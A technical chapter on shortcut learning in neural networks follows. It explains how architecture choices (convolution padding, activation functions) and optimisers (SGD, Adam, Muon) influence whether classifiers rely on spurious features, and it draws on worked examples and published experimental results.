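When every training run ends in the same shortcut, changing the random seed won't help, but changing the architecture might. In principle, an architecture can make a shortcut impossible, whatever the data and the optimiser favour. The stars and moons seem to be an example, with location as the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design", and theirs did keep its accuracy when the shapes moved. Later in the same paper, they say only that convolutions make it harder for a model to use location, which is a soft preference rather than a hard constraint. Which description is right depends on how the network handles the edge of the image.

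### Why convolution should discard position

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so a white pixel in the top right can count towards "star" while one in the top left counts against it. A convolutional layer instead has a small grid of weights, called a filter, and applies the same filter everywhere in the image. In one dimension, with a filter $f$ of $2k+1$ weights, an input $x$ and an output $y$, the operation is

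$$y[t] = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} f[j]\,x[t-j]$$

A filter of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights however large the image is.

Sharing the weights in this way makes the layer equivariant to translation. If an object moves three pixels to the right, the pattern in the output does too. If $T$ is the shift and $F$ is the layer, then $F(Tx) = T F(x)$. The output still shows where the object is, so the network needs a final step that ignores location. Global max pooling keeps only the largest value in the output, and global average pooling keeps only the mean. Neither value changes when the pattern moves, so the whole network $g$ is invariant, meaning $g(Tx) = g(x)$. If this held exactly, a star would get the same scores in every quarter of the canvas, and no choice of weights could make the network detect position.

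### How position gets back in

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested translation invariance on a very small network. The task was to tell whether a patch lay in the top left or the bottom right of an image, and the patch was identical in both classes. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) and global max pooling. It classified the images perfectly, although a translation-invariant network could only have guessed.

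The explanation is that images have edges. Near an edge, part of the filter falls outside the image. The usual method, called "same" convolution, centres the filter on each pixel and treats the missing pixels as zeros, so that the output is the same size as the input.

Suppose the input is a row of $n$ pixels, all black except for one white pixel with the value 1, and the filter has five weights, all zero except $f[2] = 1$. The equation above then reduces to $y[t] = x[t-2]$, which shifts the row two places to the right. A white pixel at position 1 moves to position 3. One at position $n$ would move to $n+2$, but the output stops at $n$, so the pixel is lost. Max pooling returns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. In two dimensions, a filter whose only nonzero weight is in a corner distinguishes the top left from the bottom right in the same way.

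A filter of this size reaches only two pixels from the edge, but each further layer enlarges the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect one output value. In deep networks, the receptive field is often several times the size of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert tested how far the effect extends by placing small photographs in one of two corners of a black square and surrounding the square with an ever wider black border. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 by 33 pixels, could no longer tell the corners apart once the edge was far away. ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, still could at 128 pixels from the edge, and no pixel in a standard-size ImageNet photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Filters from networks trained on ImageNet also carried information about position further than random filters did, although they had been trained to recognise objects.

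Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that larger pre-trained networks also encode position. They trained a small add-on to predict each pixel's horizontal coordinate from a network's internal features. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true coordinates when it used features from ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when it used the raw image alone. With the ResNet-152 features, the correlation rose to 0.99 on plain white images, which contain no clues to location.

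Islam and colleagues attribute the effect to the zeros around the image and conclude that a network without padding encodes no position. Kayhan and van Gemert find that unpadded convolution is the most vulnerable type. The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Without padding, each output value depends only on the pixels beneath the filter, so a plain white image gives the same value everywhere, which reveals nothing about position. But an unpadded filter never extends past the edge, so only one of its five weights is ever applied to the outermost pixel of a row, while all five are applied to a pixel in the middle. An object near the edge therefore affects the final classification differently from the same object in the centre.

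### The remedy and its price

Kayhan and van Gemert's remedy is "full" convolution, which adds enough zeros around the image for every weight of the filter to pass over every pixel. The output therefore grows slightly at each layer. They tested it on images of a red block and a green block, where the task was to say which was on the left. In training, both blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. The i.i.d. test kept this arrangement and the o.o.d. test reversed it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

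| Treatment of the edge | I.i.d. test | Positions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| "Same", padded with zeros | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| "Same", wrapped around to the opposite side | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| "Full", padded with zeros | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Invariance requires the equal scores in the last two rows, since the second test set is a copy of the first with the positions exchanged. Full convolution removes the shortcut but lowers the i.i.d. score by ten points compared with the usual padding. A developer who chose among these networks by i.i.d. accuracy would choose one that fails when the positions change.

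The change did no such harm on real photographs. Full convolution raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% when there were only 50 training images per ImageNet category. With the whole dataset, the two versions did about equally well, but the full version took 15% longer to train.

Ordinary networks with full convolution still weren't exactly invariant to shifts. Kayhan and van Gemert shifted each test image by two random amounts and checked whether a ResNet-34 gave both versions the same label. It did so for 87.6% of the pairs with the usual padding and 90.1% with full convolution. The labels still differed for some pairs partly because these networks shrink their internal maps by skipping positions, so a one-pixel shift can change which values are kept. Blurring the maps before shrinking them raised the figure to 91.5%.

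### Shortcuts that are not symmetries

An exact invariance holds for any data, loss or optimiser. But to build one in, the designer has to anticipate the shortcut and be able to express it as a symmetry, meaning a set of transformations that never change the correct answer. Moving a star across the canvas is one such transformation.

Other shortcuts remain available even then. The average of all pixels is exactly invariant to shifts, and the white-pixel rule for stars and moons uses only that average. The convolutional network that kept its score when the shapes moved may therefore have learned their size instead.

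Texture is harder to rule out. A classifier that relies on texture may call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. Making a network invariant to texture would require an operation that changes any object's surface but keeps its shape, and that operation would first have to find the object and its outline. Backgrounds are hard to rule out for the same reason. Replacing the grass behind a cow requires knowing which pixels belong to the cow, which is a large part of the problem the network was meant to solve.

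The word-overlap shortcut is a problem because it ignores word order, so an architecture exactly invariant to word order would force the model to use the shortcut.

Constraints can also remove things a model needs. BagNet-33 cannot relate parts of an object that lie more than 33 pixels apart, so it cannot represent the overall shape of anything large. Position is often useful too, since photographs tend to have the sky at the top and sofas near the bottom. Kayhan and van Gemert say that networks should use position where it does distinguish the classes. Islam and colleagues found that position information helped networks label each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, but made them worse at recognising textures. Choosing a symmetry therefore means making an assumption about the task, and the architecture suits the task only as far as that assumption holds.

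### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It usually receives each patch's position as part of its input, so it has no built-in tendency to ignore position. This suggests that it is more prone to positional shortcuts than a convolutional network, and the available evidence supports this.

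Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image in four small datasets, with its position indicating the class. All the networks they trained scored almost perfectly on test images with the square and much worse on those without it. Transformers lost the most accuracy, convolutional networks the least, and fully connected networks fell in between. But this shortcut depended on position, which convolution makes harder to use, so the ranking may not hold for other shortcuts.

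Neither a convolutional architecture nor a transformer rules out relying on texture instead of shape. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained small networks of both kinds to recognise four shapes, each of which usually came with its own texture. They then tested the networks on images in which the texture belonged to a different shape. The convolutional network got 5.6% of these right and the transformer 3.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so both were following the texture.

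In a second experiment, with handwritten digits, the network with attention did much better than the convolutional one on images whose texture conflicted with the digit. When the texture had always matched the digit in training, the attention network classified 48.0% of these images correctly and the convolutional network 3.2%. When the texture had matched only a quarter of the time during pre-training, the figures were 95.4% and 63.3%, even after further training in which the texture was a good guide to the digit.

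So neither architecture is safer in general, and the data can matter more than the choice between them. The small convolutional network that scored 5.6% on shapes reached 81.2% when Park and colleagues began its training with random textures. All of these networks were tiny by current standards. Comparisons between large pre-trained models are harder to interpret because the models usually differ in training data as well as architecture.

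### What a network prefers before training

Both kinds of network can represent rules based on texture or shape, so the differences between them come from biases that favour one kind of rule without excluding the other. An architecture's biases are easiest to see in untrained networks, because no optimiser is involved.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights and looked at the functions that resulted. Most of these networks had two inputs and one output, so the researchers could evaluate each on a grid of points and draw the result as a greyscale picture. They then measured its complexity in several ways. One was to decompose the function $f$ into waves, with $\tilde f(k)$ for the strength of the wave of frequency $k$, and take the average frequency:

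$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

A smooth gradient scores low and random noise scores high. The other two measures were the order of the polynomials needed to describe the function and how well a standard algorithm could compress it. All three measures largely agreed.

Networks with ReLU almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. Networks with other activation functions (the nonlinear step after each layer), such as tanh or a sine wave, produced far more complex functions as they became deeper or their weights grew. This makes sense because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, so enlarging a layer's weights and biases only rescales its output, whereas $\tanh(cz)$ becomes steeper as $c$ grows and approaches a sudden step. Normalising each layer's values and adding shortcuts around layers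 also made the functions simpler, multiplying internal values together made them more complex, and changing the width made no difference.

The preference persists through training. On a task whose label flips repeatedly as the sum of the inputs grows, ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly but did well on new examples only if the flips were far apart. Networks with some other activation functions also learned the versions with more frequent flips. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, which could be trained in the usual way but was practically useless.

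Teney and colleagues' most relevant experiment uses pictures of handwritten digits next to a coloured band. The network had to predict a number proportional both to the digit and to the intensity of the colour, so either was enough to predict it. They multiplied the input of each activation function by a constant $\alpha$, which changes a layer from $\phi(Wx+b)$ to $\phi(\alpha(Wx+b))$. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations and a small $\alpha$, the networks relied on the colour. They did better on the digit as $\alpha$ grew to an intermediate value, and worse again beyond it.

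Changing $\alpha$ does not change which functions the network can represent, because the weights can absorb it. It is only a soft preference, but it was enough to change which solution the network learned. Finding the best value required a test in which colour no longer matched the label, so someone had to know about the shortcut already.

### Generalisation without gradient descent

If randomly drawn networks already tend to compute simple functions, the optimiser may matter less than most researchers had assumed. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an optimiser called guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly.

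The method is feasible only for very small training sets, because a rule that labels at random has one chance in 65,536 of getting 16 two-class examples right, and about one in four billion for 32. The researchers therefore used 2 to 32 images from two classes and LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights. Some settings of the weights fit the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images does not guarantee good test performance. Yet the guessed networks classified the test images about as accurately as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser.

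Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. Even a blind search will therefore usually find a good one. Teney and colleagues repeated the result with a different loss function but could not repeat it with their network that has no frequency preference. The bias therefore comes from how the architecture turns weights into functions, not from the loss.

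The comparison with SGD was less fair than it looked. In slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang's team noted that SGD did much better unless they compared only networks with similar training loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, then found that SGD had been put at a disadvantage by starting weights so large that the loss was nearly zero as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, at which point training nearly stopped. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the guessed networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy, while SGD reached 83.6% with the large starting weights and 96.3% with standard ones.

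Choosing labels at random would give about 50% accuracy, so the architecture and 16 examples account for most of the improvement over chance, and gradient descent adds another 13.5 points. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks improved results with SGD but not with randomly guessed weights.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that more data narrows the gap. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and used a method from physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit the training data reach each level of test accuracy. The table compares the most common test accuracy among these settings with the accuracy gradient descent reaches, in per cent, for their basic network on ten classes of handwritten digits.

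| Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |

The trend is not perfectly regular, since for a deeper network the gap rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points when the training set grew from 300 to 600 images. Even 600 images is a very small training set, so it is unclear whether the gap would disappear with more data.

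Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices and has to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. They proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the network becomes wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data. In a version without nonlinear activations, guess-and-check gets better as the network becomes deeper, until it is perfect.

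Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more general result for ReLU networks. Suppose that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the correct labels, and draw a much larger one, of width $W$ and depth $D$, at random from all those that fit $n$ training examples. With high probability, its error rate on new examples is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The bound is so low because a large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, with most of its remaining weights free to vary. These copies take up far more room than the networks that fit the training data by accident and fail on new examples.

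But the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, as they do in all the experiments on guess-and-check. The theorem requires only that the small network be right on that distribution, and a network that computes a shortcut can meet this condition as well as one that computes the intended rule. For stars and moons, a randomly drawn network that fits enough examples should agree with both the position rule and the shape rule on i.i.d. images. The theorem doesn't determine which rule the network follows when a star moves. The counting argument behind it suggests the position rule, because the rule that needs the smaller network should have more copies, and in a fully connected network the position rule needs little more than one weighted sum of the pixels.

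## Optimiser: which of the fitting solutions training reaches

When many settings of a network's weights fit the training data, the optimiser's rule for taking each step affects which of them training reaches. Researchers call this preference the optimiser's implicit bias because it comes from the steps and not from any term in the loss. In Peleg and Hein's comparison, it raised i.i.d. accuracy by 13.5 points over guess-and-check, which guesses weights until they fit the training data. A shortcut also passes the i.i.d. test, so this gain does not show whether the optimiser changes which feature a network uses.

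### Two features and two optimisers

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show that it does. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The second input is $y$ itself and serves as the core feature. The first input is $Bz$, where $z$ is a shortcut that equals $y$ in every training example and $B$ is its strength, such as the brightness of a coloured patch. The model's output is

$$f = w_1 B z + w_2 y$$

and the sign of $f$ is the predicted label. The margin of an example is $yf$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. In training $z = y$, so every example has the margin $w_1 B + w_2$. The weights (0, 1), which use only the core feature, fit the training data perfectly. So do the weights (1, 0), which use only the shortcut, and infinitely many mixtures of the two.

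Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that weight. The gradient for $w_1$ is always $B$ times the gradient for $w_2$, because $w_1$ multiplies an input that is $B$ times as large. If both weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio $B$ to 1 throughout training. Adam, the default optimiser for many deep networks, keeps a running average $m_j$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_j$, of the gradient's square. Its step is

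$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The factor $B$ appears above and below the line and cancels, so the two weights grow equally. Scaled to give a training margin of 1, the weights are

$$w_{\text{GD}} = \frac{(B,\,1)}{B^2+1}, \qquad w_{\text{Adam}} = \frac{(1,\,1)}{B+1}$$

Now suppose that the shortcut flips after training, so that $z = -y$. The margins become

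$$\frac{1-B^2}{1+B^2} \;\text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{1-B}{1+B} \;\text{ for Adam}$$

| Strength of the shortcut, $B$ | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.98 | −0.82 |

Both models are right on every flipped example when the shortcut is weak and wrong on every one when it is strong. The optimiser only changes how much each model relies on the shortcut. The model trained with Adam relies on it less than the one trained with gradient descent when $B$ is above 1 and more when $B$ is below 1, so which optimiser is safer depends on $B$.

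Neither optimiser finds the intended weights (0, 1), although the architecture can represent them. With these data and this starting point, gradient descent can't leave the line through (0, 0) and $(B, 1)$. This failure depends on the data. If the training set contained a single example with $z = -y$, the smallest weights that gave every example a margin of at least 1 would be (0, 1), by either optimiser's measure of size.

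### The general result

Those measures of size come from theorems about linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear model labels without error. Cross-entropy has no minimum on such data, because doubling the weights of a correct classifier lowers the loss without changing any prediction. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, late training mostly makes the weights longer while slowly turning their direction towards a limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for gradient descent this limit is the direction of the weights that solve

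$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert_2$, the $\ell_2$ norm, is the ordinary length of the weight vector. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) contains the corresponding proof for Adam, with the length replaced by the $\ell_\infty$ norm $\lVert w \rVert_\infty$, which is the size of the largest single weight. Giving other inputs weights of that same size does not increase this norm, and Adam's solution tends to use many inputs equally.

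These results apply to the end of a very long training run. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction converges far more slowly than the loss. The result for Adam also assumes that each step uses the whole training set. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per step ended closer to the $\ell_2$ solution on random data and provably reached it on one specially structured kind of data. Batch size makes no difference in the two-feature example, where every training example has a gradient in the same direction.

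A large margin helps explain why a classifier passes an i.i.d. test. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points to known bounds on the error of large-margin classifiers on new examples. But like Madhow and Wang's theorem, these bounds apply only to the training distribution, where neither solution to the two-feature problem makes errors.

Adam's preference also depends on how the shortcut is spread over the inputs. Suppose the shortcut occupies $k$ inputs of size $B/\sqrt{k}$ each instead of one input of size $B$. Its Euclidean length is still $B$, so its influence on gradient descent is unchanged. But Adam gives every input the same weight, so for Adam the inputs add up to a shortcut of strength $\sqrt{k}\,B$. With $B = 4$, the margin on flipped examples is −0.88 for gradient descent whatever $k$ is. For Adam it is −0.78 when the shortcut covers 4 inputs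 and −0.96 when it covers 196.

*Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) reports this reversal in an experiment with the same two values of $k$. A shortcut spread over 4 inputs resembles a coloured patch in the corner of an image, and one spread over 196 resembles a faint tint. The study compares SGD with an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights against AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. At equal training loss, AdamW performed much better than SGD when the patch was reversed and much worse when the tint was reversed. All 3,920 test predictions under SGD were the same for the patch and the tint.

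### Simplicity bias, and Adam's lead on benchmarks

Before researchers compared optimisers in this way, many regarded a preference for shortcuts as a general property of networks trained with SGD. In 2020, Shah and colleagues built datasets with a simple feature, on which a straight line could separate the classes, and a complex feature, which needed a more complicated boundary. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two-layer networks trained on these datasets with SGD relied heavily on the simple feature even when it predicted the label slightly less well than the complex one. Earlier work had found that networks learn nearly linear rules first and add complexity later, which suggested that longer training might help. But Shah and colleagues found that the reliance remained even after training converged.

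Vasudeva and colleagues then asked whether the bias came from the networks or from SGD. They compared SGD with Adam on six datasets that each contain a known spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of them. This is the lowest accuracy on any group when the test examples are grouped by label and spurious feature, and the worst group is usually one where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. Figures are percentages, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

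| Task | Spurious feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land or water bird | Background | 72.0 (0.9) | 73.4 (2.6) |
| CelebA: blond or not | The celebrity's gender | 67.6 (3.1) | 68.2 (2.7) |
| MNLI: relation between sentences | Negation words | 54.4 (1.6) | 67.2 (1.9) |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7 (4.2) | 69.6 (2.2) |
| Dominoes: car or truck | Handwritten digit above the photograph | 0.8 (0.4) | 14.2 (3.2) |
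| Boolean function (overall accuracy) | One input | 89.6 (1.9) | 97.9 (0.7) |

Adam is ahead in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the lead is smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD was also 11 points worse on average over the groups, so part of the gap may just be due to SGD training the language model badly. MNLI is more convincing because the average scores differed by less than 2 points, while the worst-group scores differed by 13.

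The Dominoes result also shows that the better optimiser can still produce a network that relies mostly on the digit. When the digit matched the label in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy with either optimiser was below the 50% expected from guessing between car and truck. When it matched in 99%, Adam's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%. The network had still learned some useful information from the photographs. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only its last layer, on data in which the digit was no longer informative, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam.

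In a further test, they put a small red patch on images of the digit 0 and a green one on images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours. After the swap, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network's predictions matched those of a purely linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which is consistent with SGD having learned a simpler rule. However, the shortcut was a concentrated patch, which is the arrangement that favours Adam.

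Vasudeva and colleagues trace the difference to the same equalising of step sizes as in the two-feature example. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network on data with one cluster of negative examples on the left and two clusters of positive examples on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal position is the stronger signal, and gradient descent turns every unit towards it, so the boundary is straight. A simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, moves equally far in both dimensions, so some units end up pointing diagonally and the boundary bends around the clusters. The paper notes that simplicity bias can help on i.i.d. tests, and does not conclude that Adam is always better.

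### One feature at a time, or all together

Muon, a more recent optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4 among other language models, goes further than Adam in evening out the steps. Adam treats the weights of a layer as separate numbers, whereas Muon treats them as a matrix. One can write the matrix of proposed changes as $G = USV^\top$, a sum of patterns that each link one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths of these patterns. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and changes the weights by

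$$\Delta W = -\eta\, U V^\top$$

so a weak pattern gets as large a step as a strong one. (In practice it computes this approximately.)

To see why this matters, take a two-layer linear network, in which the effect of a feature on the output is a product $a = uv$ of one weight from each layer. Let $s$ be the effect that fits the data, and let both weights start equal and tiny. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

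$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

The growth rate has a factor of $a$ because a near-zero weight in one layer shrinks the gradient of its partner in the other. Each feature's effect is therefore negligible at first, grows exponentially at a rate of about $2s$, and levels off at $s$. This means that features with slightly different strengths can be learned at very different times. For example, if two features with $s = 4$ and $s = 1$ both start at $a = 0.0001$, then by $t = 2.5$ the strong one has reached its full effect and the weak one only 1.5% of its own.

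An idealised Muon instead increases $u$ and $v$ at a constant speed, so $a = t^2$ for both features. The weak feature is fully learned at $t = 1$, when the strong one is only a quarter learned, and the strong one is fully learned at $t = 2$. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) set out this contrast in general form in *To Use or not to Use Muon* and prove a similar one for simplified attention layers. Simplicity bias here means that gradient descent learns the strongest feature first and adds the others later.

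Whether that is good depends on which feature is strongest. Dragutinović and colleagues added one lit pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the digit. They trained a small convolutional network with either SGD or Muon, and its fully connected final layers allowed it to use the pixel's position. They tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit. The SGD network relied on the handwriting alone for much longer than the Muon network. At the end of training, when the two cues disagreed, the SGD network followed the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

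SGD was more accurate than Muon on the plain digits when the pixel was dim, but less accurate when it was bright. This reversal matches the two-feature table, with brightness in the role of $B$. Both networks encoded both features internally throughout, so the optimisers differed in how much each feature influenced the answer. In the basic setup, SGD also beat Adam, contrary to what the earlier benchmarks would suggest.

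The comparison uses each network's best accuracy on plain digits at any point in training. Finding that point requires already knowing about the shortcut, as did tuning the constant in Teney and colleagues' work.

SGD's preference helps most in two other tasks from the same paper. In the first, a network receives the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and has to send the right vector to one of seven outputs. Training covers 14 of the 49 pairs of source and output. Both SGD and a simplified Muon fitted these 14 pairs perfectly, but only SGD's network was right on the other 35. Under SGD, a pathway that serves all the pairs again grows faster than pathways that serve only one, because it receives gradient from all of them, and Muon removes this advantage.

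In the second task, a small transformer learned to count round a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD then handled steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, almost as well as steps of 2. Models trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW did not. In both tasks, the general rule was also the one that gradient descent learns fastest, which need not be true of other tasks.

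### A shortcut that arrives first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a simple feature that is learned first can hinder the learning of a second feature. Their inputs are lists of $d$ signs, each +1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, which is +1 exactly when the first two signs differ (the "exclusive or", XOR). The third sign is the shortcut and equals $y$ except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. XOR is therefore the more accurate rule, though only slightly if $\lambda$ is small.

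SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network, using fresh examples at every step. The third sign, the shortcut, correlates with the label by itself, so its weights receive a useful gradient from the start. Neither the first sign nor the second correlates with the label on its own. Both the shortcut and the XOR feature grow exponentially, but the shortcut starts ahead by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. It soon gives most examples a large positive margin, so the cross-entropy gradient from those examples almost vanishes and the XOR feature nearly stops growing.

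The theorem covers a training run that would be long enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the shortcut is right and zero on the rest. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the conflicting examples must become rarer as $d$ grows.

With a fixed share of conflicting examples, the picture is less bleak. In simulations with larger $\lambda$, the network did eventually learn XOR, in units separate from those that kept using the shortcut. For a single idealised unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the XOR feature grows once the shortcut has settled:

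$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This gives 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict with the shortcut, 0.09 when 1% do and 0.014 when 0.1% do. In the linear case, one conflicting example was enough to change the solution training eventually reaches, but this formula suggests a network could take a very long time to reach it. The result concerns only SGD and doesn't establish whether Adam or Muon would escape sooner.

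### Twenty optimisers with the same failure

Changing the optimiser sometimes makes no difference. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer on 3,124 inputs, of which only 80 carried information about the label. In the hardest half of the examples, the label was the product of four hidden signs. They tuned 20 optimiser configurations, including SGD, Adam, Muon and many variants, and every one scored at chance on those examples (49.86% to 50.53%).

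They then fixed the first-layer weights of the 3,044 irrelevant inputs at their random starting values. The inputs still entered the network, but training could no longer adapt to them. For the three optimisers that Zhang and Liu retested, accuracy on the hard examples changed as follows, in per cent:

| Treatment of the irrelevant inputs | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.2 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
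| Removed only at test time | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Weights frozen during training | 70.6 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| Removed in training and testing | 83.1 | 79.7 | 72.8 |

The second row shows that the damage happens during training, since hiding the irrelevant inputs afterwards doesn't repair it. This task contains no shortcut, yet ordinary training fails on the hard examples even in an i.i.d. test. The result shows that which weights may change can matter far more than the rule for changing them. Freezing also cut the number of adjustable weights by 97%, so some of the gain may come from having fewer weights to fit. The remedy requires knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant, and in another of the paper's tasks, accuracy on the hardest examples stayed near chance even with all the irrelevant inputs removed.

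Elsewhere, the optimisers differed, but not consistently. When only a tenth of the examples followed a particular rule, Muon scored 67.6% on them and SGD 55.6%. When Zhang and Liu froze the weights of the background noise, both scored between 84% and 85%, and Muon's lead disappeared. In a third task, the label was the majority of 17 noisy votes, and an extra cue matched the label in 90% of training examples. On examples where the cue was wrong, Muon scored 24.7%, SGD 35.7% and Adam 38.3%.

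That last failure is partly structural, in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Without the cue, all three optimisers reached only about 80% accuracy. SGD's scores with the cue imply an accuracy of about 92% on data like the training set, so ignoring the cue would have lowered i.i.d. accuracy considerably.

### The recipe matters as well as the name

Naming the optimiser, such as SGD or Adam, does not fully describe how a network was trained. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of a small image classifier's random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, training accuracy reached at least 99.5% at every scale, but i.i.d. test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes over the data hardly changed the range in test accuracy across scales.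 With Adam and Muon, the range was only about 4 points.

The two-feature example suggests why. Gradient descent changes the weights only along the direction $(B, 1)$. If the starting weights have a component at right angles to that direction, no amount of training removes it, and it becomes unimportant only as the rest grows. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, does remove it. With a decay strength $\lambda$ and learning rates $\eta_k$, the component shrinks by a factor of about

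$$e^{-\lambda \sum_k \eta_k}$$

Das and colleagues use the sum in this exponent, rather than the number of passes over the data, to measure how far the influence of the starting weights has faded in a network trained with weight decay. Raising SGD's learning rate tenfold and adding strong weight decay reduced the range to 0.3 points. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated it and reached 94.2%. Someone comparing untuned SGD with well-tuned Adam could therefore attribute an effect of the learning rate or weight decay to the optimiser.

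### Equal errors, different functions

The networks in that experiment differed in i.i.d. accuracy, so an ordinary test could have identified the bad ones. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied models that such a test could not distinguish. The models predicted how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate the next day. The researchers combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned each of the 12 combinations separately, and trained each 13 times. The errors on 564,795 held-out observations were nearly the same, and only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed significantly.

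To test whether the models also made the same predictions, Cortesi and colleagues trained them from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, so that only the optimiser differed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models trained with different optimisers made predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than models trained with one optimiser and different seeds. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer. Two models' predictions differed by 5% to 17% of a typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of that error.

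The models also used the past differently. With one architecture, the model trained with Muon relied more on price movements from the middle of the 100-day input, and the one trained with Adam relied more on recent days. In portfolios built from the forecasts, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between models with similar returns for the risk taken, which matters to an investor who pays for each trade. The study shows that the optimiser changes the function when the error stays the same. It doesn't show that any optimiser finds a better function, because it has no intended rule against which to judge the models.

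### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

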